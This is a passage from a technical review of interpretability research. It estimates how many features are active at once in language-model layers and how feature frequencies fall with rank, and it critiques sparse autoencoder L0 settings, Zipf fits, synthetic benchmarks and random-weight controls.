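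For the later layers, Deng and colleagues ran the four BERT models on 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Every layer counted as sparse by the normalised loss. The embedding layer was the sparsest, and the number of active features generally rose over the next layers and fell again towards the end. They suggest that the middle layers hold more high-level features and that the last ones mainly keep what is needed for the prediction. They lacked the computing power to adapt λ to each layer and used one value per model, which weakens the comparison between layers, as they partly acknowledge. The same λ penalises a layer with large activations less than one with small activations, so some of the differences between layers could come from activation scale.

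### Where the measure stops working

The normalised loss flattens as the number of active features grows, so it could not have been used to detect a large count. In the main synthetic test it flattened at about 40 active features, so 50 and 500 would have given similar losses. The range of counts that can be told apart is also smaller in lower dimensions. In 64 dimensions, the measures had trouble separating data with 20 active features from data that was not sparse at all.

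Doubling the number of true features from four to eight per dimension did not harm the measures' performance, and at eight they were accurate up to readings of about 32. But Deng and colleagues warn that the measures may perform worse when features outnumber dimensions by much more, because a sum of many different directions starts to look Gaussian.

With 1,024 features and 40 of them active at a time, each feature occurs about 640 times in 16,384 vectors, which is often enough for an algorithm to find its direction. If there were a million features, with 40 still active at a time, the average feature would occur less than once in the same number of vectors. More data would help, but the rarest features would always be the last to become detectable. The superposition hypothesis is about language models with very many rare features, and a check at eight features per dimension may not carry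 over to them.

### L0 in current sparse autoencoders

SAEs have since replaced sparse coding for this kind of work. They cope with far larger dictionaries and datasets, and each comes with a number that looks like an estimate of E, its L0. For the open SAEs that most researchers use, L0 is usually between 10 and 150:

- For layer 8 of GPT-2, a widely used open SAE has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, as Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, report.
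- For Gemma 2, Google published many SAEs per layer under the name Gemma Scope. The "canonical" ones have an average L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).
- For Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The model card for one of the 4-billion-parameter models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists target values of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, and recommends the middle band for most tasks.

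Because a researcher can set L0 to either 15 or 100 for the same layer, L0 does not measure how many features are active in that layer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs, makes the choice explicit even for designs that control L0 only through a penalty. Its training code tracks a running average of L0 and adjusts the penalty until the average reaches a target.

Several newer designs let the number of active latents vary from token to token. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) shares a total number of active latents across a batch, so that tokens that are hard to reconstruct can use more than easy ones, but that total is still a setting. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses a small extra network to set the number of latents for each activation, but its loss includes a penalty that grows once the mean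 exceeds a value k picked by the trainer. Such designs may give some idea of how much the active count varies between inputs, which also affects the critical width, but they don't provide an estimate of its mean.

### Looking for the right L0

If E has a definite value, an SAE should show signs of error when its L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for such signs in SAEs trained on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features correctly, but when the L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of several features.

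The training objective causes this mixing. When L0 is too low, some active features have no active latent to represent them. A latent that is on can then reduce the error by pointing partly towards another feature that often occurs with its own. At an L0 of 5, the mixed SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true directions. They also proved, for a simplified SAE and perpendicular features, that the true directions are not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Good reconstruction at a low L0 therefore doesn't show that the L0 is right. Setting L0 too high also led to mixing, although many latents stayed correct.

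One can detect mixing without knowing the features. If many latents partly align with the same common feature, they also partly align with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore computed the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions and looked for the L0 that minimised it. In the artificial data, the minimum was at an L0 of 11, and it stayed roughly there when they represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions.

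They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and a range of L0 values on two small language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. In layer 7 of the Llama model, the similarity had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of the Gemma model, it fell steeply as L0 rose, then stayed almost flat over a wide range. In both cases the steep part ended at an L0 of about 200. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimate an L0 of 200 to 250, although the minimum was nearer 250 to 300 for one of the two SAE designs they tried. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, less than half of what it should be by this measure.

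A separate test supports these values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers to detect labelled properties of text from a handful of latents. Across more than 100 tasks, the classifiers did best at about the same L0, which makes it less likely that 200 is a quirk of the similarity measure. The agreement was weaker at high L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using their measure to rule out clearly wrong values, especially low ones, rather than to find an exact optimum. It would also be useful to run the measure on data without sparse features, as Deng and colleagues did with theirs, to see whether a minimum appears there too.

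In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, a single L0 is a compromise between latents that need different thresholds.

### Estimates from description length and vector length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed reconstruction error. Transmitting an activation means naming each active latent and giving its value, so with D latents and B bits per value the description takes at most about

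L0 · (B + log₂ D) bits

For the GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, but naming the entry takes about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms that their formula adds.

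The shortest description therefore lies somewhere between the extremes. Ayonrinde and colleagues located it for images of handwritten digits, where the best latents resembled pen strokes, but not for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the comparison requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. Changing L0 while keeping the number of latents fixed changes the error, so the criterion cannot be used to choose an L0 for a given dictionary size.

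Even where the criterion works, the shortest description can underestimate E when features are correlated. Suppose two features are each active on 40% of inputs and occur together on 30%. The true active count is 0.8. An SAE could instead use three latents, one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. This reduces L0 to 0.5 with the same reconstruction. It also shortens the description from 1.94 to 1.82 bits per input if features are simply on or off.

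Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, estimate the number of active features from the length of the activation vector. If the active features' directions are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of their weighted sum is close to the sum of their squared coefficients. Their SAE therefore switches on latents, largest first, until the sum of their squared coefficients matches the squared length of the activation vector. In layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2, this gave an L0 (the number of active latents) of 2,037, 2,067 and 2,104.

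Those numbers are hard to accept as estimates of E. GPT-2's activations have only 768 dimensions, so 768 independent directions are enough to build any activation vector exactly. The SAEs that Lee and colleagues trained for comparison reconstructed layer 6 almost perfectly with 1,024 active latents. The result also depends on the weight of an extra loss term that rewards matching lengths. Lee and colleagues used 1/32, a common value for such terms. In layer 6, L0 was 2,344 with a weight of 1/16 and 315 with 1/128.

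Their error bound doesn't help either, because it gives an upper limit on the sum of squared coefficients only if no two of the 12,288 latent directions overlap by more than about 1/12,000. With that many directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.035. The two lengths may still agree on average if overlaps of opposite sign cancel, but this becomes less plausible as the number of active latents grows beyond the number of dimensions.

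### The range for E

The best available estimate for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b is about 200 active features, which is probably too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 artificial features, the similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6. That is the average number active among the 25 most frequent features, while the average for all 50 was 11. An SAE with 32,768 latents would likewise leave out features too rare to get a latent.

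The size of the shortfall depends on how fast frequency falls with rank. Suppose that the c most common features are always on and that feature i is active with probability c/i after that, which corresponds to a frequency exponent of a = 1. The active count of the n most frequent features is then about

c · (1 + log(n/c))

If 32,768 features contribute 200 to the active count, c is about 24. The active count would then be about 280 for a million features and about 450 for a billion. If frequency falls more slowly, with a = 0.8, the counts would be about 430 and 1,800. Rare features add more to the count in this case because there are so many of them.

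For the middle layers of models with one or two billion parameters, E is therefore plausibly between 200 and 500, and values above 1,000 are possible if the frequency curve is flat enough. Values in the tens, which the usual L0 settings might suggest, fit the evidence poorly for these layers, though they may be right for embeddings and for very small models. With a million equally frequent features, an E of 200 to 500 corresponds to a critical width of roughly 1,700 to 3,800 dimensions, and Gemma-2-2b's width of 2,304 falls within that range. Larger models have plenty of SAEs but no comparable estimates of E.

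## Estimating how often each feature occurs

Extending an estimate of E beyond an SAE's latents requires knowing how fast firing probabilities fall with rank. The frequency exponent a measures this, and it also determines how fast loss should fall with width in weak superposition. Researchers have mostly estimated a by counting how often SAE latents fire.

### From firing counts to an exponent

Researchers run text through the model and the SAE and record which latents are active on each token. A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. They then sort the latents from most to least frequent and plot log frequency against log rank. If the i-th most frequent latent has frequency p_i ∝ i^(−a), the points lie on a straight line with slope −a.

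The height of this line reveals little about the model, and any information about features must come from its shape. Latent frequencies add up to L0, so their mean is L0 divided by the number of latents, and whoever trains the autoencoder chooses both. As expected, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study from OpenAI, found that the typical latent activated less often as the dictionary grew while the number of active latents stayed fixed.

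Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured slopes for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents activate only above a learned threshold. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found steeper curves. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latent activations on each token, on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2b. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, with 64, 128 and 256 active per token respectively, so the average latent always fired on one token in 256. Slopes in the middle of the curve ranged from −1.00 to −1.20, and frequencies fell sharply in the tail.

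For GPT-2, Ayonrinde fitted the curve p_i ∝ 1/(i + 6.8)^a, where p_i is the frequency of the i-th most frequent latent, and found that a was about 1.0. The offset of 6.8 flattens the curve among the most frequent latents and has little effect beyond rank 100. A power law with an exponent near 1 is known as Zipf's law, after the linguist who described it for word frequencies.

Some estimates don't use SAEs. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well language models recall facts, fitted a power law to the frequencies of 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and obtained an exponent of 1.23. This is close to the 1.24 that an earlier study led by Michaud estimated for "quanta", hypothetical units of what a Pythia language model learns, but the match may be a coincidence. In OpenAlex, the exponent varied from about 1.0 among broad fields to between 3 and 4 among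 niche topics, so no single power law describes the whole catalogue.

| Source | What was counted | Fitted range | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma Scope SAE (JumpReLU), 16,000 latents | Ranks 100–10,000 | 0.74 |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma Scope SAE (JumpReLU), 32,000 latents | Ranks 100–10,000 | 0.57 |
| Peter and Søgaard | TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, 16,000–65,000 latents | Middle of the curve | 1.00–1.20 |
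| Ayonrinde | SAEs on GPT-2 | Whole curve, best at ranks 100–20,000 | 1.0 |
| *Predictable Confabulations* | Scholarly concepts, no language model | Whole curve | 1.23 |

For Gemma models alone, the exponent ranges from 0.57 to 1.20. The two studies differ in SAE design, fitted range and amount of training. Peter and Søgaard used 50 million training tokens and say Gemma Scope used at least ten times as many. It isn't possible to tell which of these differences is responsible for the gap in exponents.

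### Converting the Gemma Scope slopes

Michaud and colleagues write the frequency law as p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), so a = 1 + α. By this definition, their slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 give α = −0.43 and α = −0.26. They suggest instead that the slopes imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but those numbers are values of a.

The error changes how much of the total activity is attributed to rare features. If α were 0.5 to 0.7, a would be 1.5 to 1.7, and a limited number of common features would account for most activity. When a is below 1, the sum of firing probabilities keeps growing with each added feature, and rare features together account for most of it. If a slope of −0.74 continued to a million features, about two thirds of the features active on an average token would rank below the 16,384th, too rare to have a latent. An SAE that missed so many would probably reconstruct activations badly unless rare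 features have small values, so the shallow slope may not continue that far.

The correction also affects the question of whether SAEs might spend most of their latents on tiling a few multidimensional features, which is why Michaud and colleagues wanted α. In their analysis, this happens only if α is larger than β, an exponent for how quickly extra latents reduce the error on such a feature. They measured a β of about 0.05 for one kind of artificial feature. An α of 0.5 would exceed this, but a negative α cannot exceed any positive β. However, the analysis assumes that α is positive. If α were negative, the loss would rise as the dictionary grows, because the formula for the total loss with N latents is N^(−α).

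Michaud and colleagues also tried a method they call highly speculative. They set α equal to the exponents 0.07 and 0.34, which other researchers had measured for how language-model loss falls as the number of parameters grows. This conversion does follow their definition and gives values of a between 1.07 and 1.34. After the correction, the other method gives a value of a below 1.

### Power law or log-normal curve

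A slope summarises the curve well only if the curve is a power law. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, latent frequencies are roughly log-normal. On a log-log plot of frequency against rank, a log-normal distribution bends steadily downwards, so the slope depends on where one measures it.

Suppose the frequencies are log-normal and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.2. With 16,384 latents, the slope is −0.42 at rank 100 and −1.9 at rank 10,000, and a straight line between those two points has a slope of −0.73. With twice as many latents, the line between the same ranks has a slope of −0.58, because rank 10,000 is then less far down the curve. These slopes are close to the measured −0.74 and −0.57. Two dictionaries can therefore have curves of the same shape and still give different slopes when the fitted ranks are fixed, although the agreement doesn't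 prove that the frequencies are log-normal.

The quality of the fits doesn't settle the matter, because sorted frequencies can only fall, and almost any sorted list gives a high R² (the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains). R² was 0.87 to 0.89 for Peter and Søgaard, and 0.87 is a poor result for sorted data. For Ayonrinde it was 0.98 over the whole curve and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000.

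A more serious problem is that the latents of an SAE can follow a Zipf curve before any training. In a control experiment by Ayonrinde, they did so up to about rank 3,000, compared with about 24,000 after training. Untrained latents point in random directions and can't correspond to features, so a good fit over the first few thousand ranks is weak evidence about features. On a logarithmic scale, ranks 100 to 3,000 make up three quarters of the range that Michaud and colleagues fitted.

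Better evidence that features occur at unequal frequencies comes from imposing a frequency distribution on the latents during training. In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs, each latent has a quota of tokens in every batch and is active on the tokens where its signal is strongest. Ayonrinde compared equal quotas with quotas that follow a Zipf curve, using activations from layer 6 of GPT-2. When the SAE's output replaced the original activations, Zipf quotas preserved more of the model's predictive performance, recovering over 10% more of the loss than equal quotas.

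This result counts against equal frequencies, the setting of most toy experiments, and an untrained SAE can't explain it. It is weaker evidence about the exponent, because quotas with a = 0.7 or a log-normal shape might have done just as well. Ayonrinde's recipe applies the quotas only in a final stage, to SAEs already trained without them, so equal quotas might do badly partly because they disrupt a dictionary whose latents already have unequal frequencies.

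Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found roughly Zipfian statistics for 32,768 latents in text-retrieval models, so the pattern isn't limited to models that generate text. However, they counted the documents that contain each latent, so a latent that fires once in a document counts as much as one that fires on every token. The exponent of such a curve can differ from that of a curve based on token counts. *SynthSAEBench* uses a Zipf curve by default for its artificial features, but it cites Ayonrinde's work among its reasons, so realistic SAE behaviour on that benchmark is not independent evidence for the curve.

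### Latents active on more than a tenth of tokens

The latents at the frequent end of the curve are hardly sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a dense latent as one that is active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers could remove dense latents from the frequency curve if they were by-products of SAE training. But if they reflect the language model, some of its features violate the toy models' assumption that features are usually absent.

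Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2b and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They set the activations to zero in that subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't eliminate dense latents.

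The same dense latents also recur in separately trained SAEs. For layer 8 of GPT-2, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the two densest latents were always one that becomes more active later in the text (about 40% of tokens) and one that is more active earlier (about 35%). The next densest was a latent for the first token, active on about 30% of tokens. A latent for repetitive text was active on about 20%.

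Many dense latents have a recognisable function. Some track a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text, which is relevant to predicting almost any token. Others, in the final layers, promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter; the latent for R is active on 16% of tokens. Sun and colleagues also found a pair of latents that affects how confident the model's predictions are. Removing the pair changed the spread of the predicted probabilities. Most of this change disappeared when they froze the model's normalisation step, so the pair seems to act through that step.

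The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense activity comes from particular directions in the model, but weaker evidence that each dense latent is one frequent feature. If many sparse features shared a small subspace, an SAE might represent them with a few dense latents, and removing the subspace would remove those latents too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are mixtures of this kind, and could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

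Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to cover a direction along which activations vary both ways. A feature that is always present but changes sign could then appear in the frequency curve as two latents that are each active half of the time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests instead that training has partly failed and that the less frequent latent only cancels false activations of the other. Two mutually exclusive features that share a dimension, as in the toy model, would also look similar. A pair could therefore represent one feature or two, and if it represents one, that feature could fire twice as often as either latent.

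The number of dense latents is roughly what Zipf's law predicts. In layer 25, 21 dense latents promote a letter, which is 20% of the total, so there are about 105 dense latents. On the a = 1 curve that extended the estimate of E, latent i fires with probability c/i beyond rank c. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, c is about 12, so about 120 latents would fire on more than 10% of tokens. These would supply about 40 of the 100 latents active on an average token, although they make up less than 1% of the dictionary.

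This agreement is loose, because the last two layers have more dense latents than the middle ones and the count depends on L0. In GPT-2, SAEs began to learn many more dense latents once L0 reached about 256, and especially at 512. Raising L0 to match a high estimate of E can therefore change the high-frequency end of the curve being measured.

### Concepts too rare for a latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied rare features. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked whether each concept had its own latent. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it and selected the five most active latents. Claude described what these latents respond to, and a human judged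 whether any description specifically matched the concept.

The chance that a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name occurred in text similar to the training data, rising from near zero for rare names to near one for common ones. It reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest SAE, 65% of latents were dead and about 12 million were live, so the chance reached 50% at slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by each SAE's number of live latents, the curves of chance against frequency for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

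This result implies an estimate of a at much higher ranks than the direct fits cover. If an SAE assigns latents to features in order of frequency, the threshold with N live latents is the frequency of the Nth most frequent feature. If the threshold falls as 1/N while N grows from 1 million to 12 million, a is about 1 over that range. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a possible explanation.

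The estimate assumes one latent per feature and treats the frequency of a concept's name as the frequency of its feature. But a latent for tungsten might fire on several tokens around each mention, and on passages that describe the metal without naming it, so it could fire much more often than the name occurs. The SAEs had fewer than 300 active latents per token. If the largest SAE had close to 300 and its latents' frequencies followed Zipf's law, its rarest live latent would fire on about one token in 570,000, roughly 20 times as often as a name at the threshold occurs. A constant factor of 20 would leave the exponent unchanged, but nobody has checked that the factor is the same for common and rare concepts.

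A concept without a latent in the SAE may still be a feature of the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The model evidently had the information about the rest, perhaps as a combination of more general features. Missing latents therefore can't confirm the toy models' prediction that, under weak superposition, rare features are missing from the model itself.

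Image models show the same dependence on frequency. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that an SAE had no latent for purple underparts, which are rare in its bird photographs. It also found that larger dictionaries match more labelled concepts even without training, because more latents produce more accidental matches. Such matches could inflate the apparent coverage of the largest dictionaries for Claude, but they don't explain why common concepts had latents and rare ones didn't.

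Under Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compared such rare features to dark matter and suggested that researchers might never extract the rarest ones. But rare features probably don't account for everything SAEs miss. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of an SAE's error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly struggled with the same contexts as smaller ones. If missing rare features were the only problem, a larger dictionary should reduce the error in many of those contexts.

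### How a finite dictionary changes the slope

The curve of latent frequencies has to end at the last latent. Because coverage declines gradually, the cut also changes the slope before the end. When some features of frequency p have no latent, the remaining latents move up in rank, and the curve falls too fast. If each latent fires as often as its feature, then at frequency p

measured exponent = a × (mean coverage of features more frequent than p) / (coverage at p)

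Coverage, the share of features that have a latent, is lower for rarer features, so the measured exponent is higher than the true one. If half of the features at frequency p have a latent, compared with 80% of the more frequent ones, a true exponent of 1 appears as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A finite dictionary can therefore produce the steep tails that Peter and Søgaard and Ayonrinde observed even if the true frequencies follow a power law throughout.

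Training can steepen the tail further. Ayonrinde points out that rarely active latents receive few updates, which makes them less useful and rarer still. Small samples have a similar effect. Peter and Søgaard counted firings on 100,000 tokens, or only about 200 passages at their training context length of 512 tokens. A latent for a topic that appears in one passage in a thousand would be missing from about 80% of such samples.

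Other errors can raise or lower the estimated frequencies. A feature with no latent of its own may activate a broader latent and raise that latent's frequency, while splitting a common feature between several latents lowers the highest frequencies. Michaud and colleagues list three other reasons why latent frequencies may not follow feature frequencies: absorption (a specific latent firing in place of a general one), latents that represent combinations of features, and tiling.

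A slope would be more trustworthy if it stayed the same as the dictionary grew. In both Gemma studies it became shallower, as we would expect if the cut had steepened the smaller dictionaries' curves. If it did, the true exponent at those ranks could be lower than the measured one.

### Consequences for weak and strong superposition

The prediction for weak superposition depends on the features that rank beyond the model's width, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2b. Most of the direct fits cover ranks at or near the lower ones, and only the threshold result for Claude extends to ranks in the millions. But the predicted losses differ so much between the two regimes that a rough estimate of the exponent a is enough to tell them apart. With 10 million features, doubling the width from 2,304 would reduce the loss in weak superposition by about 2.5% for a = 0.74, 8% for a = 1 and 18% for a = 1.24. In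 strong superposition it would halve the loss. Weak superposition can match that only if a is about 2, far above the estimates from latents. The mistaken reading of the Gemma Scope slopes puts a between 1.5 and 1.7, which would raise the reduction in weak superposition to between 30% and 38% and make the regimes harder to tell apart.

The same uncertainty matters more for the critical width. If the 32,768 most common features contribute 200 to the active count, a million features give an E of about 280 for a = 1, 510 for a = 0.74 and 880 for a = 0.57. The formula E log(n/E) then gives critical widths of about 2,300, 3,900 and 6,200, and unequal frequencies raise these somewhat. A million features would therefore just about fit into Gemma-2-2b if a = 1, but many of them would not fit with either of the Gemma Scope slopes.

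## Testing the measuring tools where the answer is known

Estimates of the active count and the frequency exponent come mainly from SAEs, which are trained to give sparse descriptions whether or not the model's own features are sparse. Researchers can check SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose, and on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Artificial activations

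*SynthSAEBench* builds 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features with random directions, of which 34 are active on average. Firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%, with a nominal frequency exponent of 0.5. Two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does (as "golden retriever" implies "dog") and siblings never fire together. Weak random correlations link the features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because real SAEs presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

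The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct the activation from just their first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, did best, with a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

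These scores limit how wrong a latent's frequency can be, because

latent's frequency / feature's frequency = recall / precision

For a latent with an F1 of 0.88, the ratio of recall to precision can be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.27. For the logistic regressions, with an average precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968, it is about 0.99. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so a higher L0 gives higher measured frequencies.

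False firings inflate the measured frequencies of rare features by a larger percentage than those of common ones, which flattens the frequency curve. The same percentage error in every latent would leave the slope unchanged. Suppose interference makes every latent fire falsely on one token in a thousand. A feature active on 10% of tokens appears active on 10.1%, while one active on 0.01% appears active on 0.11%. Over this range, a true exponent of 1 would look like 0.65.

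Changing one property of the data at a time had mostly small effects in *SynthSAEBench*. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 but improved reconstruction, because an SAE can use fewer latents by mixing features that occur together. More variable feature strengths brought the latents' directions closer to the true feature directions but lowered F1, because weak activations are hard to tell from interference. A deeper hierarchy changed the ranking of SAE designs little.

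Very unequal frequencies did more damage in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). They placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and L0. Firing probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 6% to 0.0003%. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

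That result is a bigger problem for listing features than for estimating how many are active, because the most frequent 8% of these features supply about 55% of the activity and the most frequent 43% almost 99%. Recovery also depended heavily on the SAE design. When all features were equally frequent, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, recovered three out of 3,200.

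Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the number of features and the frequency exponent separately. They used 768 dimensions, 60 active features, a total of 3,072 to 12,288 features, and exponents from 0 to 1. Recovery fell as either the number of features or the exponent rose. Even with equal frequencies, the mean cosine similarity between true directions and their matched TopK latents dropped from 0.98 for the smallest set of features to 0.18 for the largest. A similarity of 0.18 is close to chance, since the nearest neighbour of a direction in *SynthSAEBench* has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. Short training may explain part of the drop, because these SAEs were trained on five passes through a million samples, compared with 200 million samples in *SynthSAEBench*.

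To apply any of these results to a language model, we need to know which test resembles that model. *SynthSAEBench* argues that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. But that comparison covers only pairs of directions, and interference also grows with the number of active features per dimension.

| Data | Dimensions | Active features | Active per dimension | Recovery by SAEs |
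|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | 768 | 34 | 0.04 | Best mean F1 about 0.88 |
| Choi and colleagues, equal frequencies | 768 | 60 | 0.08 | TopK cosine similarity from 0.98 down to 0.18 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 7–9% of features; 43% for TopK |
| Gemma-2-2b, estimated | 2,304 | 200–500 | 0.09–0.22 | Unknown |

If the estimates of E are right, Gemma-2-2b is two to five times as crowded as *SynthSAEBench* and closer to the tests in which SAEs did badly.

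### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

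A language model described what each SAE latent responds to, then used the description to predict which tokens activate it. In the larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, and only the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar. In the smallest models the trained networks did better, as Anthropic had found for a one-layer transformer in 2023. All the SAEs in the main comparison had 32 active latents per token by design, so L0 couldn't differ between trained and random networks. Interpretable latents and accurate sparse reconstruction are therefore not evidence that a model has learned those features.

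Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve the sparse structure of their input. If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum with the same weights and new directions. Random networks may also create apparent sparsity. When they passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input consisted of sparse features. The activations in Deng and colleagues' study did better than plain Gaussian noise, but in any layer after the embeddings, such a result is weak evidence of learned sparse features.

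The variety of tokens that activate a latent did distinguish the networks. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The random-network result also casts doubt on the frequency curve. A latent that fires on a single kind of token fires as often as that token appears, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAEs, shows that token counts in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law. A random network should therefore also produce a Zipf-like curve of latent frequencies. An exponent near 1 would be evidence about what a model has learned only if it differed from the exponent of a random copy.

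Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160 explained 85% of the variance. With its latent directions fixed at random values, the SAE explained 58%. When the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, it explained 79%. SAEs restricted in this second way had nearly the same interpretability scores as ordinary ones.

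The looser restriction is a weaker control than it sounds, because the SAE can still learn a good deal under it. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its start. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fixed directions are a fairer control. SAEs that use them reconstruct activations much less well, which suggests that ordinary SAEs do find real structure in them.

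### Splitting, absorption and tiling

An SAE can find real structure but divide it into different features than the model does. For example, a model might have ten features with firing probabilities of 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on down to 1%. These follow a power law with a = 1, and their active count (the average number active at once) is 0.29. The most frequent feature fires on text about sport, the second on football and the fourth on tennis.

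In splitting, the SAE represents one feature with several rarer latents. If it replaces the sport feature with four latents for different contexts, each may fire on 2.5% of tokens. In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire where a specific one does, because the specific latent's direction already includes the general part. The sport latent then misses the 5% of tokens about football and the 2.5% about tennis, and fires on only the remaining 2.5%.

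Tiling affects features that need more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. Suppose the most frequent feature is of this kind. The SAE can represent the circle with 20 latents, each covering a separate arc and active on 0.5% of tokens. Or it can use four latents, one for each direction along each of two axes. Two of these are active at once, and each is active half the time the feature is present.

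| Case | Latents | Latent frequencies | Slope from first to last latent | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 10 | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, … 1% | −1.00 | 0.29 |
| Splitting into four | 13 | 5%, 3.3%, five at 2.5%, … 1% | −0.63 | 0.29 |
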